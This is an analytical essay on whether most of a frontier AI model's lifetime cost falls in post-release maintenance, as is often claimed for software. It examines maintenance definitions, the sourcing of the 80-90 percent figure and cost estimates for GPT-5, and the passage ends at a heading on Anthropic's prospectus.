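# Software maintenance and the patching of deployed AI models: does most of the cost also fall after release?

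## What counts as maintenance, for software and for an AI system

Software maintenance means changing a product after its delivery to repair faults, keep it usable as the technology around it changes, and add what its users ask for. Textbooks usually present it as the most expensive part of a product's life, and a common figure is 80 to 90 percent of the total cost. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also change after release, as their developers correct, update and eventually withdraw them. The question is whether most of the cost of such a system also falls after release, and whether that money is spent on maintenance.

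A developer would plan differently depending on the answer. If the software pattern holds, a company that budgets mainly for training a model has left out most of the bill, and it will need people who stay with the old model when their colleagues move on to the next one. Ordinary software firms know this conflict well. SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter of the software engineering profession's reference guide, describes maintainers in constant competition with developers for resources, and teams that write the next release while they send out emergency patches for the current one. (A patch is a limited change to a released product, meant to alter one thing and leave the rest as it was.)

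Safety work depends on the answer too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, reliable testing before deployment has become harder, in part because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Problems can therefore go undetected until after release and then need repair in a product that people already use. The answer also matters legally in the European Union, where, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models start with the first large training run and extend to modifications after the model reaches the market.

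### Four types of maintenance

The field takes its definitions from international standard 14764, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2022). The final draft of that edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2021), defines software maintenance very broadly, as the "totality of activities required to provide support to a software system". This includes planning before delivery, and user training and a help desk afterward. The types of maintenance are narrower, since each is a modification of the product after delivery. The narrower sense is the useful one for a comparison with AI. It covers changing a product after delivery to correct it, adapt it, improve it or prevent later faults, but not running the product unchanged.

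The four types differ in what the change is for:

- Corrective maintenance repairs a problem that someone has discovered. A calendar app shows meetings an hour late, and the developer fixes the time-zone calculation.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its environment changes. A phone maker brings out a new operating system, and a bank alters its app so that it still runs.
- Perfective maintenance improves the product for its users, or makes it faster or easier to maintain. Users of a photo program ask for a better search function and get one.
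- Preventive maintenance repairs a latent fault before it causes trouble. A programmer notices that a ticketing system will run out of ticket numbers next year and makes room for more.

The draft also has a fifth type, additive maintenance, for relatively large new functions, with a note that larger changes can call for a new development effort. Emergency maintenance, an unscheduled change to keep a system running until a proper repair is ready, counts as corrective.

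Most software maintenance consists of adapting and improving software rather than repairing it. *Software Maintenance and Evolution*, by Bennett and Rajlich, cites the best-known survey on this point, in which Lientz and Swanson found in the late 1970s that around 75 percent of maintenance effort went into adaptive and perfective changes and about 21 percent into correcting errors. A count of maintenance work at an AI company should therefore include much more than bug fixes.

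### From request to release

Bennett and Rajlich also describe how a single change proceeds, using the example of a university that wants its registration system to turn away students with a hold on their record. The request is phrased in users' terms, without reference to the program's code.

A maintainer first analyses the request. For a fault report, this means reproducing the fault; for a new function, it means working out which parts of the program the change would affect and what it would cost. The organisation then decides whether to go ahead. Next, the maintainer has to understand the code well enough to find where "course registration" happens in it. Bennett and Rajlich cite a finding that understanding the code takes more than half of all maintenance resources, and SWEBOK puts it at about half.

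The programmer then makes the change. An altered component may no longer fit the components next to it, so the programmer has to adjust those too, and sometimes the ones next to those. If the code for registration is scattered through the program, it is better to first gather it in one place, without altering what the program does, and then make the change. Next, the team tests that the new rule works and reruns a selection of older tests to catch regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it. Finally, the team updates the documentation and releases the new version.

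Maintenance responds to events, whereas development works towards requirements, an agreed statement of what the system must do. *Taxonomy of Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a set of lecture notes from Eastern Mediterranean University, treats this as the major difference between the two kinds of work. Its examples of events that lead to a maintenance task being scheduled are a customer's change request and the discovery of a set of bugs. The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft lists further causes, among them new security threats, changes in connected systems and obsolete components. Because nobody can list these events in advance for a particular product, managers often fund maintenance as a continuing level of effort, with a queue of tasks in order of priority.

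The contrast is not clear-cut, because SWEBOK classes corrective and adaptive maintenance as reactive but preventive and perfective maintenance as proactive. A programmer who repairs a latent fault, for example, is not answering a complaint. Discovering the fault could count as an event, but then so could almost any reason for doing work. The claim that maintenance responds to events is still meaningful if an event is defined as something that happens after release and calls for a change to a product already in use.

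### Maintenance in life-cycle models

A life-cycle model describes the phases a product passes through, from first plans to withdrawal, and managers use it to plan work and cost. In the waterfall model, where each phase follows the one before, maintenance is the final phase of development. Eastern Mediterranean University's *Introduction. Basic concepts* contrasts this with models that give maintenance its own life cycle, with repeated rounds of understanding the code, modifying it and revalidating it. Managers who follow the waterfall model will tend to see maintenance as the last part of a project, whereas in a separate life cycle it is a continuing activity that starts from an existing system and needs its own staff and procedures.

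Some practitioners reject the division between development and maintenance. Warne (2023), in *there is no software maintenance*, argues that software development is one continuous process and that maintenance is more of it. Current practice gives this view some support. Jeff Offutt, in George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution*, observes that companies now often release a deliberately partial version and add to it over time, and he is unsure which type of maintenance that would be. The cost question still has meaning, because a product has a release date and one can add up the spending before and after it. But if a firm releases early and keeps building, a large share of its costs will fall after release, more because of the early release than because of upkeep.

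Bennett and Rajlich divide maintenance more finely, into stages. After initial development, a successful product enters evolution, during which a team that still knows the system well can make substantial changes. Once that knowledge is lost or the design is no longer sound, the product moves into servicing, where only small patches are possible, and then into phase-out and close-down. In a variant for mass-market software, the company only services each version after release and puts all substantial changes into the next one, so users who want the new functions have to replace their version. A line of AI models in which each new model replaces the last looks much like this variant.

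### The layers of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot, contains more than a model. A user's message first reaches the serving machinery, the computers and programs that spread requests over many chips. A filter, which is a separate program or model, may check the message and block it. Surrounding code then puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text and passes both to the model. The model computes its answer from this input and its weights, the numbers learned in training. While doing so, it may call a tool, such as a web search, which the surrounding code runs. Another filter may check the answer before the user sees it.

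The weights come from two stages of training. Pre-training is the large first run, and post-training shapes how the model answers and acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent gains in capability to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. But much of post-training takes place before release, and only changes to a model already in use can count as maintenance.

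The serving machinery, the tools and the surrounding code are ordinary software. Programmers wrote them, a maintainer can trace a fault in them to particular lines, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard applies to them readily. A filter is ordinary software if it consists of written rules, but not if it is a trained model. The system prompt is only partly like ordinary software. An employee can edit it or restore the old wording in minutes, as with a settings file, but the effect of the new wording depends on the weights. Nobody wrote the weights line by line, but the standard covers data as well as code, and its introduction states that all software needs maintenance, whatever technique produced it. The standard's wording could therefore cover weights, although this does not show that a maintainer could carry out the steps of the change cycle on them.

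Because there are several layers, a developer can often choose where to respond to an event. Developers already spread their safeguards across these layers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", which combines measures in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm. The layers may also belong to different companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, under which others can build the model into many downstream systems. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that builds a product on someone else's model, may write its own prompts, filters and code but have no access to the weights.

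### Operation and successor models

Operation is running the product for its users without changing it. The standard excludes operation from maintenance and gives backup, recovery and system administration as examples. Budgets often combine the two. GAO's *Software Operations and Maintenance*, part of a cost guide from the US Government Accountability Office, treats them as one phase and notes that help-desk support and perfective maintenance often make up most of the effort. Teaching notes from Eastern Mediterranean University classify stopping and restarting a program to clear its internal state as preventive maintenance. Their example is the Patriot missile's control software, which lost targeting accuracy after running for a very long time; the troops did not know that switching the computer off and on after eight hours would help. A restart does not change the program, so under the narrower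 definition it is operation.

Operating an AI model mostly means inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests. Each request uses computing power, so a company could spend a great deal on a model after release without ever changing it. If inference counted as maintenance, heavy use alone could make maintenance a large share of the total cost.

Maintenance is harder to separate from building a successor model, a new model that replaces an earlier one. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft, an extension of capability or a mid-life upgrade often becomes a new development project, and SWEBOK notes that maintainers may refuse requests above a certain size and send them to a developer. Neither gives a general rule for how large a change can be and still count as maintenance. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines use a different test. As the law firm Orrick summarises them in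 *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider later does with the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. A downstream company can create a new model by modifying the original, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. On that reading, two models that a company sells under different names could legally be one model.

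Whether most of the cost falls after release can depend largely on what counts as maintenance. Much of the maintenance recorded in software surveys consists of new functions for users, and an AI company may deliver the same kind of improvement in a successor model. If successors count as maintenance, so does nearly everything a company does after its first release. Excluding them, however, means that some work that would count as maintenance for a word processor will not count for a chatbot. The narrower definition still gives the more informative test. It treats changes to the released model and the layers around it as maintenance, and building a replacement as development. A checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that the developer trains further and releases under the old name remains a borderline case.

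### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for expecting AI to follow the software pattern runs as follows:

1. Most of the cost of software falls after release.
2. That money pays for event-driven changes to the delivered product.
3. Events of the same kind arise for deployed AI models.
4. Developers can respond to them with limited, checkable changes to the same model.

Therefore, most of the cost of frontier AI will fall in maintenance.

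This is an argument from analogy, and the four premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. Training before release, or inference after it, might cost so much that maintenance stays below half of the total. The fourth premise also matters more than its place in the list suggests. If developers cannot make such changes to a model, the same events will push them towards building a successor, and that spending counts as development.

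## Where the 80 to 90 percent figure comes from

Premise 1 is that most of the cost of software falls after release. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is weaker support for this than it appears, because its sources are weak and the few measurements that exist point to a lower average.

### The paper behind the figure

A popular online encyclopedia gives the 80 to 90 percent range and cites *A Conceptual Framework of Challenges and Solutions For Managing Global Software Maintenance* (2015), by Ulziit, Warraich and colleagues. They studied how companies manage maintenance when their staff work in several countries. They reviewed 44 earlier studies and interviewed five practitioners, but did not measure costs. Their introduction puts maintenance at around 60 percent in the 1970s and at "about 90% and more" in the 1990s and 2000s. For the higher figure, they cite a 1996 handbook for practitioners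 and a 2000 magazine article about old business systems. For the 60 percent, they cite the 1980 book in which Lientz and Swanson reported their survey of 487 data-processing organisations.

Lientz and Swanson's book does not seem to support the 60 percent figure. Jim Bird, who writes about software development, bought a copy because published accounts of it disagreed. His DZone article, *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, reports that staff in the 487 organisations spent on average half of their time on maintenance, which is not the same as 60 percent of cost. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Software evolution is costly*, also cites Lientz and Swanson for "roughly 60% of total life cycle costs". The number may come from their pilot study of 69 organisations, in which 60 percent of maintenance effort went into improving programs, but this is only a guess.

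The rise from 60 to 90 percent is also doubtful, because it compares studies that measured different things. According to the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1981), a 1978 survey found little change in the maintenance workload during the 1970s.

### What the older estimates measured

The software economist Barry Boehm published an influential estimate in 1976. Teaching notes from the University of Central Florida describe it as partly a prediction that maintenance would exceed 60 percent of total cost, and they warn students against taking exact figures from it.

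Boehm's 1981 data come closer to what premise 1 needs. *Estimating Software Maintenance* (Mukhija, 2003) reproduces Boehm's figures for ten-year life-cycle costs in large organisations, where the maintenance share ranged from 60 percent at General Telephone and Electronics to 75 percent at General Motors. The other two cases are US Air Force command-and-control systems. Four cases are very few, and a ten-year window suits software that lasts that long. Boehm also used the survey of 487 organisations, where maintenance took 49 percent of effort, development 43 percent and other work 8 percent. Excluding other work, maintenance took 53 percent.

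Koskinen (2015), in *Software Maintenance Costs*, lists eight estimates published between 1979 and 2000, together with what each one counted:

| What the estimate counted | Maintenance share | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Money, out of all software costs | 67% | 1979 |
| Staff time in 487 organisations | more than 50% | 1981 |
| Software engineering effort | 65–75% | 1984 |
| Operating budgets for information systems | 60–70% | 1988 and 1990 |
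| Money, out of all software costs | more than 90% | 1990 and 2000 |
| Information systems budgets of Fortune 1000 companies | 75% | 1993 |

No estimate in the list falls between 80 and 90 percent. Those based on staff time, effort or budgets go no higher than 75 percent, and both figures above 90 percent come from magazine articles.

Maintenance's share of a yearly budget is also different from its share of a system's life-cycle cost. Suppose a company finishes its last new system and then only maintains what it has. Maintenance now takes 100 percent of its yearly software budget, even if the company spent far more on building those systems than it will ever spend on maintaining them. For a company that builds new systems at a growing rate, the budget share understates the life-cycle share.

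Some of the survey data are little better than opinion. In their pilot study, Lientz and Swanson asked managers how good their information was. About half said they had reasonably accurate data on how maintenance effort divided among the different types, 38 percent said they had minimal data, and 9 percent said they had no data behind their answers.

Later writers mostly offer rules of thumb. Robert Glass put maintenance at 40 to 80 percent of cost, and O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule* gives the same range with an average of 60. At the low end of that range, most of the cost falls before release. Glass also considered it a fallacy that the way to predict future maintenance costs is to look at past cost data, according to a summary of his book in Coding Horror's *Revisiting The Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. More recently, Minkiewicz's *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance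 & Support Dataset* called a share of 65 to 85 percent "generally believed" but noted that very few studies have looked at the subject, apart from work by the US Department of Defense on its own systems.

Laurent Bossavit's book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* is about claims like this one. According to *Folklore in Software Engineering* (2026), Bossavit argues that constant repetition and variation can turn folklore into fact in this field. The change from half of staff time to 60 percent of cost fits that description well. The software researcher Derek Jones credits Bossavit with showing that the probable source of the belief about maintenance's share used no cost data, but Jones says this in passing and does not name the source. *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a review by Ladkin (2018), identifies four themes, and the maintenance share is not one of them. The closest is the claim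 that defects cost more the later they are found. In *The citations game*, Bossavit traced one version of that claim, a set of ratios in which a defect that costs 1 unit to fix at the requirements stage costs 100 during maintenance.

The 80 to 90 percent figure could still be right even though its citations are weak. Only data on what systems cost and how long they last can show whether the share is really lower.

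### How the share depends on years in use

Take the cost of developing a system as 1. Let *m* be the yearly cost of maintenance as a fraction of the development cost, and *T* the number of years the system is in use. Maintenance then costs *mT* over the system's life, the whole life cycle costs 1 + *mT*, and

maintenance share = *mT* / (1 + *mT*).

The share rises with every year of use, but more and more slowly:

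| Years in use | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 20 | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 45 | 82% | 90% | 96% |

Maintenance makes up 80 percent of a system's total cost if it costs four times as much as development, and 90 percent if it costs nine times as much. If a company spends a fifth of the development cost on maintenance each year, maintenance reaches 80 percent of the total after 20 years and 90 percent after 45. The 80 to 90 percent figure is therefore plausible for a bank's core system from the 1980s, but it would be surprising for a phone app that its maker drops after two years.

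Interest lowers the share further, because a planner can set aside less than a dollar today to pay for a dollar of maintenance in 20 years. *Evidence-based Software Engineering* (Jones, 2020) gives a version of the cost formula that allows for this. At 5 percent interest and *m* = 0.2, the share after 20 years of use is 71 percent instead of 80. With these values, the share stays below 80 percent however long the system lasts.

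### Jones's data and the survivorship effect

*Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one*, a 2017 post on Jones's blog, Shape of Code, combines data on costs and lifetimes to calculate an average ratio of maintenance to development cost of about 0.81 for IBM mainframe software. At that ratio, maintenance makes up about 45 percent of the total cost, whereas a share of 80 to 90 percent would require a ratio of 4 to 9.

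An earlier post, Shape of Code's *Break even ratios for development investment decisions* (2012), describes data on both maintenance costs and system lifetimes. The cost data cover 158 IBM systems, which took from 34 to more than 44,000 hours to develop. Over their first five years, maintenance cost on average about as much as development had, which gives *m* = 0.2. The lifetime data come from a 1991 questionnaire about 95 systems at Japanese corporations that used mainframes. About half of those systems were gone after five or six years.

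Jones attributes the popular belief to survivorship bias. Most applications are retired early, after little maintenance, but a few stay in use for a long time and need a lot of it. The software now under maintenance is therefore mostly the long-lived kind. Jones estimates that 79 percent of the applications under maintenance at any moment have a ratio above 1, 68 percent above 2, and 51 percent above 5.

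For example, a hypothetical company builds ten systems a year for $1 million each and spends $200,000 a year maintaining each system in use. It drops nine of the ten after two years and keeps one for 20. After a few decades, it is maintaining 18 short-lived systems and 20 long-lived ones. Maintenance makes up 80 percent of the lifetime cost of the long-lived systems, which are more than half of the systems being maintained but only one in ten of those built. Across each year's ten systems, the company spends $10 million on development and $7.6 million on maintenance, so maintenance is 43 percent of the total.

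The average of 0.81 depends partly on the method of averaging. Jones argues that ratios call for the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. But to find how much of all the money goes to maintenance, it makes more sense to add up the costs. In Jones's book, development costs 4.9 times as much as a year of maintenance, and 87 percent of mainframe systems survive each year. Expected maintenance then comes to about 1.4 times the development cost, a share of 58 percent. Jones estimates that 79 percent of Google's online services survive each year, which would bring the share down to 43 percent. That estimate probably understates how long such services last, because it uses a list of products that Google has shut down and leaves out the ones still running. Jones's data suggest that maintenance makes up about half of the cost of an average system, but the share could be above or below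 half.

Jones acknowledges several weaknesses in the evidence and considers the main one to be the assumption that maintenance costs the same every year. In a reply to a reader, Jones finds it easy to imagine the cost falling over time, but in the book Jones expects it to grow to the most that the business can support and then fluctuate. The IBM figures cover only five years and have no breakdown by year, and different parts of such a large company may have measured differently. The Japanese questionnaire is more than 30 years old, and a small change in the curve that Jones fitted to it changes the half-life from 4.6 to 6.6 years. Jones also leaves out projects cancelled before release. Including them would lower the maintenance share because they have development costs but no maintenance costs.

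Other practitioners found the result hard to believe. In *Development vs maintenance*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Sherwood (2018) pointed to mainframe systems still in critical use after several decades and to the Linux kernel, by then maintained for about 25 years. Jones answered that a lot of software lasts a long time but much more does not, and that people notice the software that lasts. Jones also admitted knowing of only one dataset of software lifetimes.

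A reader of the 2017 post, D. Herring, objected that maintenance clearly exceeds development for products such as Photoshop and Microsoft Office. Herring recalled a talk in which a software executive put maintenance at about 15 percent of operating costs and research and development at 5 percent. Herring suggested that maintenance costs more because it grows with the number of users and the variety of their machines, while development is roughly a fixed cost. This seems plausible, and Jones's data can't rule it out because they don't include user numbers. Jones compared the ratio with the size of the development effort and found only a weak correlation (0.29).

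Herring also proposed counting the rewriting of a program as maintenance of the original. Many programs that ended early in the lifetime data would then count as continuing, and maintenance's share of the cost would rise. The narrower definition counts a replacement as development, so the proposal would change what the data mean rather than correct them.

The average matters less to a company that knows its product will last. A bank that plans to run a system for 20 years should budget for an 80 percent share if its yearly maintenance is near the IBM average. For a company that does not know whether its product will survive, Jones calculates that extra development effort to make code easier to maintain must save at least twice as much, in percentage terms, as it costs. With average IBM costs and a yearly survival rate of 60 percent, it must save six times as much.

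### Repairs and enhancements

Repairs took only about a fifth of the maintenance effort that Lientz and Swanson recorded. Enhancements for customers took the largest share, 41.8 percent in DZone's breakdown. SWEBOK reports that over 80 percent of maintenance is noncorrective, and warns that management reports that group enhancements with corrections give a misleading idea of what corrections cost.

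Not everyone counts enhancements as maintenance. Mukhija writes that they are technically and legally not part of it, and that the customer almost always pays for them, while the supplier almost always pays for repairs. In *Estimating Software Costs* (2007), Capers Jones also treats enhancements and repairs as different kinds of work, with different sources of funds and different degrees of rigour.

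Moving the customer enhancements in the 487 organisations from maintenance to development lowers the maintenance share from 53 percent to 31. If the same proportions held, an 80 percent share would drop to 47. The effect is probably greater now that companies release partial versions and add to them later. Even in the older IBM data, about 5 percent of the systems cost as much to maintain each year as they had cost to develop. Derek Jones considers this closer to continuous development than to maintenance.

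Premise 1 therefore needs two conditions. Most of the cost of software falls after release if the software stays in use for more than about five years, assuming the average IBM rate of spending, and if improvements to the released product count as maintenance. Without the first condition, the premise is about as likely to be false as true, and without the second, it is probably false for most systems.

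### AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and edit programs with little human help, could move the maintenance share in either direction. If they make development and maintenance cheaper by the same factor, the share stays the same. If they halve the cost of development and leave the cost of maintenance unchanged, the share for a system with *m* = 0.2 and ten years of use rises from 67 to 80 percent. But cheap development also makes replacing an old program more attractive than repairing it. If the company replaces that system after three years, the share drops to 55 percent.

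One recent test suggests that some maintenance work is still hard for agents. Shape of Code's *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026) discusses *Keeping Up with the Kernel*, in which Yang, Liu and colleagues had agents update Linux device drivers after a change elsewhere in the kernel. Programmers have long done this with Coccinelle, a tool that takes one description of a change, such as a new function name, and applies it to every file that needs it. The agents, which ran on DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not do very well compared with Coccinelle. Jones suspects that their training data contain few examples of the same patch across many files, and thinks it would make sense for an agent to operate Coccinelle instead of editing the files itself. The test covers one kind of adaptive maintenance and compares performance rather than cost, so it gives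 little indication of how maintenance's share of the cost will change.

Managers have preferred maintenance to new code because it is cheaper and because small changes introduce fewer mistakes, while developers are drawn to new code because it has higher status. Agents have removed the managers' first reason by making code cheap to write. Jones therefore also expects that managers will have to closely watch developers who would rather write something new.

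## What a frontier model costs before and after release

In the four months after OpenAI released GPT-5, running its products cost slightly more than developing the model had. Most of that money paid for inference. Maintenance in the software sense came to perhaps a sixth of what OpenAI spent on development and maintenance together. Both results are rough. Neither the outside estimates nor the companies' published accounts list maintenance separately, so its share has to be inferred from other items.

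### The estimate for GPT-5

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates these costs for OpenAI. The authors published the estimate in January and revised it in March, when new information led them to raise the estimated cost of inference and lower the estimated cost of sales. It covers everything OpenAI offered from 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, to 11 December, when GPT-5.2 became its main model. The available figures on OpenAI's finances are for the whole company, not single models, so the estimate also includes GPT-5.1, the older GPT-4o and the ChatGPT app.

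Running these products for 127 days cost about $5.7 billion:

- Inference cost about $4 billion. OpenAI reportedly kept a third of its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion after paying for inference, which puts the year's inference bill at $8.8 billion. The 127 days brought in 47 percent of the year's revenue, so the estimate assigns them 47 percent of that bill, plus a small sum for servers and networking.
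- Staff cost about $1 billion. OpenAI had around 3,500 employees at the time, and the estimate assigns 40 percent of their pay to running products and 60 percent to research and development (R&D). Most of the $1 billion is company stock, not salary.
- Sales and marketing cost about $0.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues took a reported figure for 2024 and assumed that it grew in line with revenue.
- Legal, office and administrative costs came to about $0.2 billion.

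OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing power, $4.6 billion on staff and $1 billion on data. There is no clean way to decide how much of this belongs to a single model. To estimate the cost of developing GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues count what OpenAI spent between 16 April, when it released its earlier reasoning model o3, and the release of GPT-5 in August, which is about $5 billion.

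### How far the estimate can be trusted

The choice of April as a starting point matters most. Some of the research behind GPT-5 predates April, since OpenAI probably drew on its work on earlier reasoning models such as o1. But part of what it spent after April will benefit later models. With the April start, 53 percent of the total falls after release. Including one earlier month of R&D, at roughly $1 billion, lowers this to 49 percent.

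The $5 billion may be a little too high. Sevilla and colleagues reach it by assigning 35 percent of the year's R&D spending to the 113 days before the release. But 113 days are only 31 percent of a year, and two thirds of them fell in its first half. If spending rose steadily through the year, as they assume, those days should account for less than 31 percent of it. At their growth rate of 2.3 times a year, the share is about 29 percent, or $4.3 billion, which raises the after-release share to 57 percent.

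Sevilla and colleagues guessed that 40 percent of staff pay goes to running products, a figure they chose to match inference's share of OpenAI's computing costs. In their revised figures, inference's share is closer to half. Assigning half of staff pay to running products would raise the staff cost to about $1.5 billion.

They also tested how much the result depends on such guesses by repeatedly drawing each uncertain cost at random from a plausible range. In 90 percent of the draws, running the products cost between 90 and 130 percent of revenue. If R&D stays at $5 billion, the after-release share is then between about 52 and 61 percent. The uncertainty about running costs therefore affects the share less than the uncertainty about when development began.

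The total excludes two payments. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, which Sevilla and colleagues leave out because they treat it as a way of dividing profits, not a cost of running a model. Microsoft also pays for inference when it runs OpenAI's models in its own products, as Epoch AI notes in a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. A model's full cost after release is therefore higher than what its developer pays.

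Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and states that the companies did not review the analysis.

### Three ways to count

The after-release share depends heavily on which costs belong in it:

| What counts after release | After release | Before release | After-release share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All running costs | $5.7bn | $5bn | 53% |
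| Staff only, without inference, sales or administration | $1bn | $5bn | 17% |
| All running costs and R&D on successor models | $10.9bn | $5bn | 69% |

The staff-only count comes closest to the definition of maintenance used for software. Inference counts as operation rather than maintenance, and OpenAI would have to pay for advertising and lawyers even if it never changed its products. If these costs stay in the total but do not count as maintenance, the maintenance share is even lower, at about 9 percent.

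The share of cost that falls after release is highest if R&D on successors is included. At 2025's average rate of $15 billion a year, OpenAI spent about $5.2 billion on R&D during the 127 days. Spending was rising, so the true amount was probably above $6 billion, which would put the share at about 71 percent. But most of this money went into building replacements, which the software definition treats as development.

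The 17 percent is only a rough guide to maintenance. It would be too high if many of the staff behind the $1 billion answer customers' questions or keep the servers running, since that work doesn't change the product. But it also leaves out the updates to released models that OpenAI pays for from its R&D budget, which makes it too low. GPT-5.1 may be one such update. OpenAI probably developed it between August and November, after GPT-5 was already in use, so its cost is in neither the $5 billion of earlier R&D nor the $1 billion for staff. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-5 further, it could count as either an update or a new model.

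Hidden maintenance is unlikely to have cost as much as development. To match it, OpenAI would have had to spend $5 billion on maintenance in 127 days. The staff item supplies at most $1 billion, so the other $4 billion would have to come out of R&D. At the average rate, that is more than three quarters of OpenAI's R&D spending over that period. The rest would have had to cover GPT-5.2, which Sevilla and colleagues think took at least two months' worth of R&D, and presumably work on later models too.

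The maintenance share depends on whether GPT-5.2 counts as an update of GPT-5, as its name suggests. Sevilla and colleagues considered this but treated GPT-5.2 as a new model because it has a later knowledge cutoff and reportedly a new architecture. Counting it as an update would move at least $2 billion from development to maintenance and raise the maintenance share from 17 percent to about 38 percent, which is still less than half.

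### How short lifetimes lower the share

A model that its developer replaces after a few months has little time to accumulate maintenance costs. By the share formula for software, *mT* / (1 + *mT*), maintenance reaches 80 percent of the total when *mT* = 4. The 127 days make *T* about 0.35 years, so the yearly rate needed is

*m* = 4 / 0.35 ≈ 11.5.

OpenAI would have had to spend 11.5 times GPT-5's development cost per year on maintaining it. With development at $5 billion, that comes to $20 billion in about four months, more than the company's revenue for all of 2025.

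The average for IBM's mainframe systems was *m* = 0.2. At that rate, a system reaches a maintenance share of 6.5 percent in 127 days. If the $1 billion for staff is a fair estimate of maintenance, the rate for GPT-5 was about 0.57, nearly three times IBM's. OpenAI may well have spent more per year on its released products, relative to development, than IBM did, but over a much shorter period. The low maintenance share therefore does not mean that OpenAI neglected those products.

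GPT-5 was the main model for 127 days, but a model can stay in use after its successor appears. Over two years of use, maintenance would reach half of the total cost at *m* = 0.5, slightly more than half at *m* = 0.57, and 80 percent at *m* = 2. The comparison with software could therefore hold for a model with a long service life, but only if the developer kept spending on it at the same rate as when it was new.

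Maintenance after release seems unlikely to account for most of a frontier model's cost, because customers move to newer models quickly. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, discussed this in October 2026, drawing on Anthropic's prospectus. According to 许's Chinese report on the discussion, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, Nanos attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to models released since April. The other 20 percent reflects the time that large companies need to upgrade. A developer has little commercial reason to keep improving a model that brings in a small and shrinking share of its revenue, though it may still have to repair it.

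Competition is one cause of the short lifetimes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly. They think models could stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 did. If so, maintenance would make up a larger share of the cost, as it does for software that stays in use longer.

### R&D and inference in company accounts

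GPT-5 is a single case. Spending by whole companies gives a broader picture, at least of computing costs. The figures for OpenAI in 2025 come from Sevilla and colleagues, and the others from breakdowns by Epoch AI:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Inference as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3bn | $8.8bn | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% |
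| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports, some of them about projections. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over, and assumed two.

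In four of the five rows, the company spent more on computing for R&D than for serving its users. But as with software, a growing company's yearly budget understates the after-release share, because much of the R&D is for later and more expensive models. Comparing OpenAI's 2025 inference spending with its 2024 spending on R&D compute corrects for this very roughly, and raises the inference share from 51 to 64 percent. So quite possibly most of the computing cost of a popular model falls after release, though that money goes to operating the model rather than maintaining it.

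The R&D column includes spending on updates, but outsiders know little about how much they cost. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024 lists updates of GPT-4o, such as versions for image generation and web search, among OpenAI's training runs. Epoch AI could only guess that these updates together took between 1 and 100 percent of the computation that went into the original GPT-4o.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate the final runs that produced released models from other R&D work, such as smaller experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. They estimate the number of calculations in each final run, convert that to chip-hours, and multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent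 at MiniMax.

OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $0.5 billion in total, including both new models and updates, so the final runs for updates cost less than that. The experiments behind those updates could have cost much more, but nobody outside the company can tell which experiments those were. The percentages also have wide error bars. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and drops to about 12 percent without the Hailuo family.

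Experiments that help a developer choose a design belong in the cost of the finished model, just as prototypes belong in the cost of a program. OpenAI's inference in 2024 cost more than three times as much as its final training runs, so counting only those runs as development would put 78 percent of the total cost after release. That share is close to the popular figure for software, but it leaves out about 90 percent of R&D compute.

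Derek Jones's software data exclude projects that a firm cancelled before release, so a strict comparison would also exclude models that the company trained but never released. This would make the after-release share somewhat higher, but Denain and Wu's figures do not separate abandoned models from useful experiments.

### Anthropic's prospectus

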